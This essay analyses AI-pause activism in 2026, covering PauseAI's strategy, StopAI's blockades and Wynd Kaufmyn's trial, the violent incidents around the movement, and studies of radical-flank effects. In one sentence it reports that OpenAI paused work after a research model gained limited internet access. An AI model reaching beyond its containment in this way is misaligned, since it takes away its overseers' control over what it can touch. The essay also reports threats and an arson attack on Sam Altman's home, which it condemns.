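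The same thing happened on a much larger scale in September. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade also spurred protest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk then backed a slowdown. Within days, Senator Murphy responded that the industry could not protect Americans and asked for binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026).

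PauseAI had prepared for a moment like this. Da Rui and Fournes expect a single event to briefly let a movement win what was impossible the week before, provided it already has people and tools in place. PauseAI had tested its rapid-response system only once, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos. In September the group protested outside Downing Street and in Berlin, and Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. That is impressive for a group whose February march drew 300 people, though signing up takes little effort and only about a thousand people reportedly came to the November rally.

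Politicians also responded, in opposite ways. Three days before the Downing Street protest, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than 70 British parliamentarians had pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards. His deputy, Louise Haigh, said the government should "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of the technology. She was citing the developers, so PauseAI can't take much credit for her change of tone. Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Dismisses AI Doomsday Warnings as a Hoax* (2026).

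OpenAI did stop some work that month, but because of an accident. According to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed with tighter containment, without waiting for its rivals.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September is much closer to what the activists want. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development, *Reason* magazine reported in November, but Congress has not passed it. Elected politicians are more likely than companies to think about voters, so public opinion probably influenced the bill more than it influenced the other steps. But the bill appeared in the same month as the insiders' warnings, so the timing can't show whether public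 opinion or those warnings mattered more.

### Does public opinion have enough leverage?

Some people who fear AI think a few contacts in the White House would achieve more than any movement. The CeSIA commenter, who wants PauseAI funded, cites what he calls the "Fable ban" as evidence. The American administration imposed this one-off ban on Anthropic's model Fable without any organised public demand for it.

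Fournes concedes that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but he argues that they will not agree to a lasting international pause without one, because a pause would hurt a powerful industry and seem to threaten national supremacy. He accepts that pressure at the top is more effective, but the industry has already spent heavily on access there, while few people work on the voters and ordinary legislators below. He adds that a president can reverse another president's overnight decision just as quickly. Anthropic's later release of a new version of Fable, Fable 5.2, in November supports this point.

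This reply is persuasive about keeping a pause in force but weaker about starting one. Da Rui and Fournes themselves say that countries restricted human cloning without a strong constituency behind the policy. They think AI differs because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing. If so, the movement will need more than a few thousand emails to outweigh those gains.

### Working where frontier AI is not built

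One would-be donor likes PauseAI's strategy but has not donated because the group has no presence in the two countries that matter most. He guesses that a treaty is three times as likely to pass if American politicians push for it than if Australian ones do, though he admits he has no evidence for the number. If he is right, campaigning in Australia is the better investment only if the same effort is more than three times as likely to persuade the Australian government as the American one.

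That is possible in a small country where few people lobby on the subject. Gould, a maths teacher with no political connections, says that he gets meetings by writing to politicians directly, and a volunteer in Tasmania was offered one after a single letter. He also points out that Australia has good relations with the United States and trades heavily with China. A colleague adds that countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither great power would see as surrender. These are sensible roles for smaller countries once the United States and China are interested in a deal, but they give neither power much reason to become interested.

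PauseAI US sends volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, but it had only three employees in mid-2026. Street protest looks weaker still in the industry's home city. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people on 17 September, the same week that tens of thousands were joining the campaign in Britain.

### Who might capture the movement

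Another worry is that campaigners will create a general demand for action on AI and that the companies will decide what action is taken. They could write rules that protect them from new competitors, or support restrictions that leave China as the sole leader. People who raise this danger cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to regulate railways and the railways later dominated. Some of them would rather negotiate in private, where there is less public anger to exploit.

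A reader replied that a captured regulator might still slow the race, and that private negotiators can be captured as well. Da Rui and Fournes take the danger of capture more seriously. To guard against it, they rely on a demand so simple that supporters would notice any change, on staying out of party politics, and on members who distrust the industry. Experience also helps, as when an Australian volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors and a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate change, warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham consortium to look responsible.

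A simple demand helps campaigners reject a company's offer of something other than a pause. It helps less when a company agrees to a pause in name and then negotiates over the details, as Amodei, Altman and Musk could do after endorsing a slowdown. Companies would try to help write the safety standards that PauseAI's charter requires before a pause can end.

### Drift towards general anger at AI

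Gould estimates that about half of the people who join PauseAI care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. He tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction, and PauseAI requires its chapters to use common messaging. Its supporters also argue that some mass movement against AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have one that takes extinction seriously.

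The London march shows how difficult this is. Da Rui and Fournes write that at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A supporter who attended says this is wrong. People sat at tables of about eight and described their worries, and one person from each table read out a summary. Extinction appeared in several summaries because some participants already believed it was a risk. The organisers had agreed to demand a pause before the march began, and as far as the supporter could tell, nobody changed their mind.

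The same attendee complains that PauseAI's representative didn't mention extinction in a speech at the march. Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders did talk about existential risk, but that its organising director, Irina Tavera, used an early speech to warn about autonomous weapons. This may be the speech the attendee meant. PauseAI has good reason to let people join over different concerns, since the march would otherwise have been much smaller. But politicians may then satisfy many of its supporters with job protection or limits on data centres and leave frontier training alone.

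Fournes is more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large, effective movement in under two years. He does not say how likely that movement would be to win a treaty. If the movement had an 80% chance of forming and a treaty were impossible without it, Gould's original 15% estimate would imply about a one-in-five chance of a treaty if the movement formed (0.15 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.19). Gould volunteered despite the low odds because he has no technical skills or capital and thinks this is probably the most useful thing he can do.

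## StopAI's blockades and the dispute over tactics

PauseAI hopes to reach critical mass within two to three years of mid-2026. StopAI's activists doubt there is that much time. In November 2025 one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, KQED reported. Anyone who believes that has reason to want a faster method than writing to politicians, and StopAI chose direct action, meaning protest that physically obstructs what it opposes.

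### How a locked door is supposed to help

StopAI's activists block OpenAI's doors, police arrest them, reporters cover the arrests, and a trial then puts the danger of AI before a jury. Kaufmyn and two of StopAI's co-founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and said they were going to court to publicise their cause. StopAI predicted that the jury in their trial would be the first to consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

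The blockades themselves achieve little, because OpenAI trains its models in data centres, which keep running when somebody locks an office door. The blockade for which Kaufmyn went to jail took place on a Saturday, when the office was closed. It served mainly as a way to get arrested, so StopAI's plan depends on the press and the court.

One jury's acquittal does not bind other courts, and even after an acquittal OpenAI could still have sued the protesters or asked police to remove them. Some supporters hoped that an acquittal would leave activists free to keep blocking the doors until OpenAI gave in.

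### The blockades and the subpoena

StopAI says Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024 and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. They kept protesting while awaiting trial. On 22 February 2025 the group chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters, and several members sat down in front of them. According to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chains.

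Reichstadter had staged similar protests before. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to Fortune (2026). In 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, demanding that Dario Amodei meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that he gave up after 30 days without a reply.

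The subpoena was more successful as publicity. In November 2025 a member of the activists' legal team served it on Sam Altman while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and the incident made national news. Reichstadter said Altman would have to testify that he was "consciously endangering the existence of humanity". Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena and the court quashed it in December, but Kaufmyn hoped to issue it again.

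Police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again on 4 December, for allegedly defying a court order to stay away. He was still in jail without bond the next day, when the trial was due to start. The court postponed it to the end of January.

### Why necessity is hard to prove

The activists planned to plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the model instruction that judges read to juries, a defendant must prove all of the following:

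1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. She actually believed the act was necessary.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Kaufmyn had a good case on several of these. The prosecutor's account mentions no injuries, she had not built the AI, and her willingness to go to jail suggests she was sincere. She could also cite respected figures to show that her fear was reasonable. StopAI often cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, who has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%, and Altman once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". This is why the defence wanted Altman on the stand. But a reasonable person would also have to believe that the blockade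 was necessary, and someone could accept Hinton's estimate yet doubt that padlocking a closed office would reduce the risk.

The emergency is harder to establish. In its guidance on a related defence, *CALCRIM No. 3402. Duress or Threats*, the council explains that necessity concerns harm "in the immediate future". A catastrophe that might come in one to three years does not fit that description well. The activists' best reply is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster, as it would if a company were about to train a system that nobody could later switch off. This argument is sound in principle, but they would need evidence that OpenAI was close to training such a system in February 2025.

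The defence would probably fail on the second requirement, because Kaufmyn would have to show that lawful campaigning was inadequate as well as slow. The police had offered her a lawful place to protest a few feet away, and StopAI (2025) itself later advertised a peaceful protest outside OpenAI. A judge could also keep the question from the jury. In a case summarised in Lexplug's *People v. Miceli*, a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to instruct the jury on necessity where the defendant had a legal alternative and had not shown that going to the police would be futile. A defendant must prove every element of the defence, so the prospect of human extinction would not make up for a missing one.

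The federal appeals court for the western states went further in *United States v. Schoon* in 1991. It ruled out the necessity defence for protesters who break a law other than the one they object to, reasoning that Congress could always act. The ruling doesn't bind California's own courts, but its reasoning would apply to StopAI, which doesn't object to trespass law.

Climate protesters have already tried the necessity defence, with mixed results. In Nanaimo, Canada, a judge accepted that climate change was an existential threat but not that it was imminent enough to excuse a crime, according to EHN's *Climate activists convicted in court despite urgency of climate change*. The Stranger reported on five people who blocked an oil train in Washington State. The jury heard all the evidence for necessity, but the judge withdrew the defence just before closing arguments. The jury convicted them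 of trespass but acquitted them of obstructing the train. Minnesota's courts let pipeline protesters argue necessity, as Common Dreams (2018) reported, but the judge acquitted them on other grounds before the jury could consider it.

Future AI protesters may have an easier time convincing a jury that their fear is reasonable, now that the heads of several AI companies have backed a slowdown. But because politicians have begun to respond, it may be harder to show that lawful pressure is useless.

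### A conviction and two weeks in jail

Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, stood trial without Kirchner and Reichstadter. About 20 StopAI members held a press conference outside City Hall on the first morning of the trial. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the safety nonprofit Evitable, came to urge others to take non-violent direct action. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to attend in response to the group's emailed press release.

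In June 2026, the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end".

It is less clear what the judge allowed the defence to argue. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury was not convinced that Kaufmyn's fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors heard her reasons. But a defendant can explain her motives even when the jury cannot legally acquit her because of them. The prosecutor's summary of the trial evidence covers the chain, the lock and the refusal to move, and doesn't mention AI risk. Unless the judge gave the necessity instruction, the verdict doesn't show what a jury of ordinary people thinks about extinction, the question StopAI had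 promised to put to them.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. She was sentenced to 14 days and went to jail in August, expecting to serve about seven. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against the development of AI. Reichstadter had already been in jail awaiting trial, so the claim is true only of jail sentences after a conviction.

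Reichstadter was free when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and he spoke outside City Hall that morning. Kaufmyn was the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so no jury there had yet heard his case. Gazetteer SF still described him as affiliated with StopAI, although the group says it removed him in 2025. Kirchner had disappeared, and a judge had issued a warrant for his arrest.

Kaufmyn got more attention in jail than she had during her trial. She spoke to Democracy Now! by telephone from her cell, the Israeli news site ynet covered her, and the Human Rights Research Center condemned her imprisonment. In the interview she warned that AI might kill everyone, but she also talked about Gaza, surveillance, suicides and lost jobs. The programme's written introduction quoted only her complaints about present harms, so some of StopAI's new audience may not have heard its main argument.

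Other people have taken direct action for different reasons. More than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that houses an OpenAI lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them, according to *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI* (Khan, 2026). They complained about jobs, water use, political influence and the technology industry's power.

Organisers with a separate website also use the name Stop AI. They called marches for an AI treaty on 14 November 2026. It is unconfirmed whether they belong to the San Francisco group, so the marches are not evidence that StopAI has grown.

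### The break with Kirchner

In November 2025, by StopAI's account, Kirchner, one of its founders, assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's money. The group also said that he had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. StopAI kept him away from the funds, expelled him and warned the police.

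On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. It told staff to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with the company's logo, Techdirt reported. Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* adds that Kirchner had posted shortly beforehand that he was no longer part of StopAI. He missed a court hearing the same day, so the judge issued the warrant.

Callers gave police a more specific allegation than the one StopAI published, saying that Kirchner had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI, according to an *Atlantic* report summarised by Futurism. Kirchner then vanished, and no attack by him followed. When Kaufmyn's trial opened, nobody in StopAI had seen him since he disappeared. She used the group's livestream to ask him to get in touch.

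StopAI acted responsibly once it saw the danger, reporting its own co-founder and accepting the terrible publicity that followed. But its commitment to nonviolence had not prevented the danger. The *Atlantic* described Kirchner as frustrated that peaceful protest was achieving too little, too slowly. A group that tells its members that everyone may be dead within three years should expect some of them to conclude the same, and StopAI was small enough that one such person could do enormous damage.

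### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Authorities allege that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and struck its glass doors with a chair. According to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), the federal complaint alleges that he told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene and a document about "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must lead by example. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

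His known link to PauseAI is slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI says that he had no role in the organisation and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". Lozano and Oyekanmi report no link to StopAI, and nothing in their account of the complaint suggests that either group knew of the attack.

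Some people online called him a "PauseAI activist" anyway. PauseAI can't vet everyone who joins a public chat server, and both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. Critics can still argue that predictions of extinction encourage violence even when the people making them reject it. But the heads of AI companies have made similar predictions, and a crime committed in response to a warning doesn't make the warning false. The criticism is more reasonable when it is about how campaigners warn people. They should also give frightened people something lawful and useful to do about the danger.

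### Whether radicals help moderates

Supporters of radical tactics argue that a radical wing makes moderates look reasonable. Opponents reply that the public doesn't distinguish radicals from moderates and turns against the whole cause. Decent evidence supports both claims, though it comes from other movements.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group was higher when the second group used radical tactics, although the moderate group's description was the same. Participants also saw the moderates as less extreme by comparison and identified with them more. Radical aims alone did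 not increase support for the moderate group.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory, in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for the moderate environmental organisation Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew most also tended to show the largest increases in support for Friends of the Earth. The overall rise is small, and other news could explain part of it, because the study had no comparison group that missed the protests.

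*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. Together, the three studies suggest that StopAI could make itself unpopular and still help PauseAI.

The benefit is likely to be smaller for AI, because it depends on people knowing both groups and being able to tell them apart. Just Stop Oil was famous in Britain and was easy to distinguish from Friends of the Earth. StopAI struggles to attract reporters, and its name is easily confused with PauseAI's. Still, the Democracy Now! broadcast is a small example of how the benefit might work. After Kaufmyn's call from jail, the programme spent much longer with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who told viewers to contact their lawmakers.

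PauseAI sees a use for radical activists but keeps its distance from them. Da Rui and Fournes borrow a scheme from the social movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which a lasting movement needs citizens, organisers, reformers inside institutions, and rebels. They cast PauseAI as the organiser and accept that radical activists can widen the range of ideas people will consider. But they fear that PauseAI would lose credibility if people took it for a rebel group, so they refuse to ally with anyone they expect "to foster violence" or to use tactics that undermine PauseAI's longer-term aims. PauseAI will publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence. Da Rui and Fournes think the damage from such an association can be reversed if PauseAI acts fast but would otherwise be catastrophic.

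PauseAI's ban on fostering violence doesn't clearly cover StopAI's blockades, which are non-violent, but its clause about harmful tactics does if PauseAI thinks lawbreaking hurts its cause. Experimental evidence also supports PauseAI keeping its distance from StopAI, since moderates gain from the contrast with radicals and a formal alliance would make that contrast less clear.

The dispute over Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, is about her language and involves no lawbreaking. Her public attacks on safety researchers and laboratory staff led to the break with PauseAI, whose statement on the Altman attack condemned "intimidation and harassment" along with violence. One argument for harsh criticism is that researchers who worry about safety but stay at a laboratory can make it look more responsible than it is, and public blame might push some of them to leave. But da Rui and Fournes regard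 resignations over safety as an important signal to everyone else, and one helped set off the surge of support in September. Employees may be less likely to speak out if they expect the activists to despise them.
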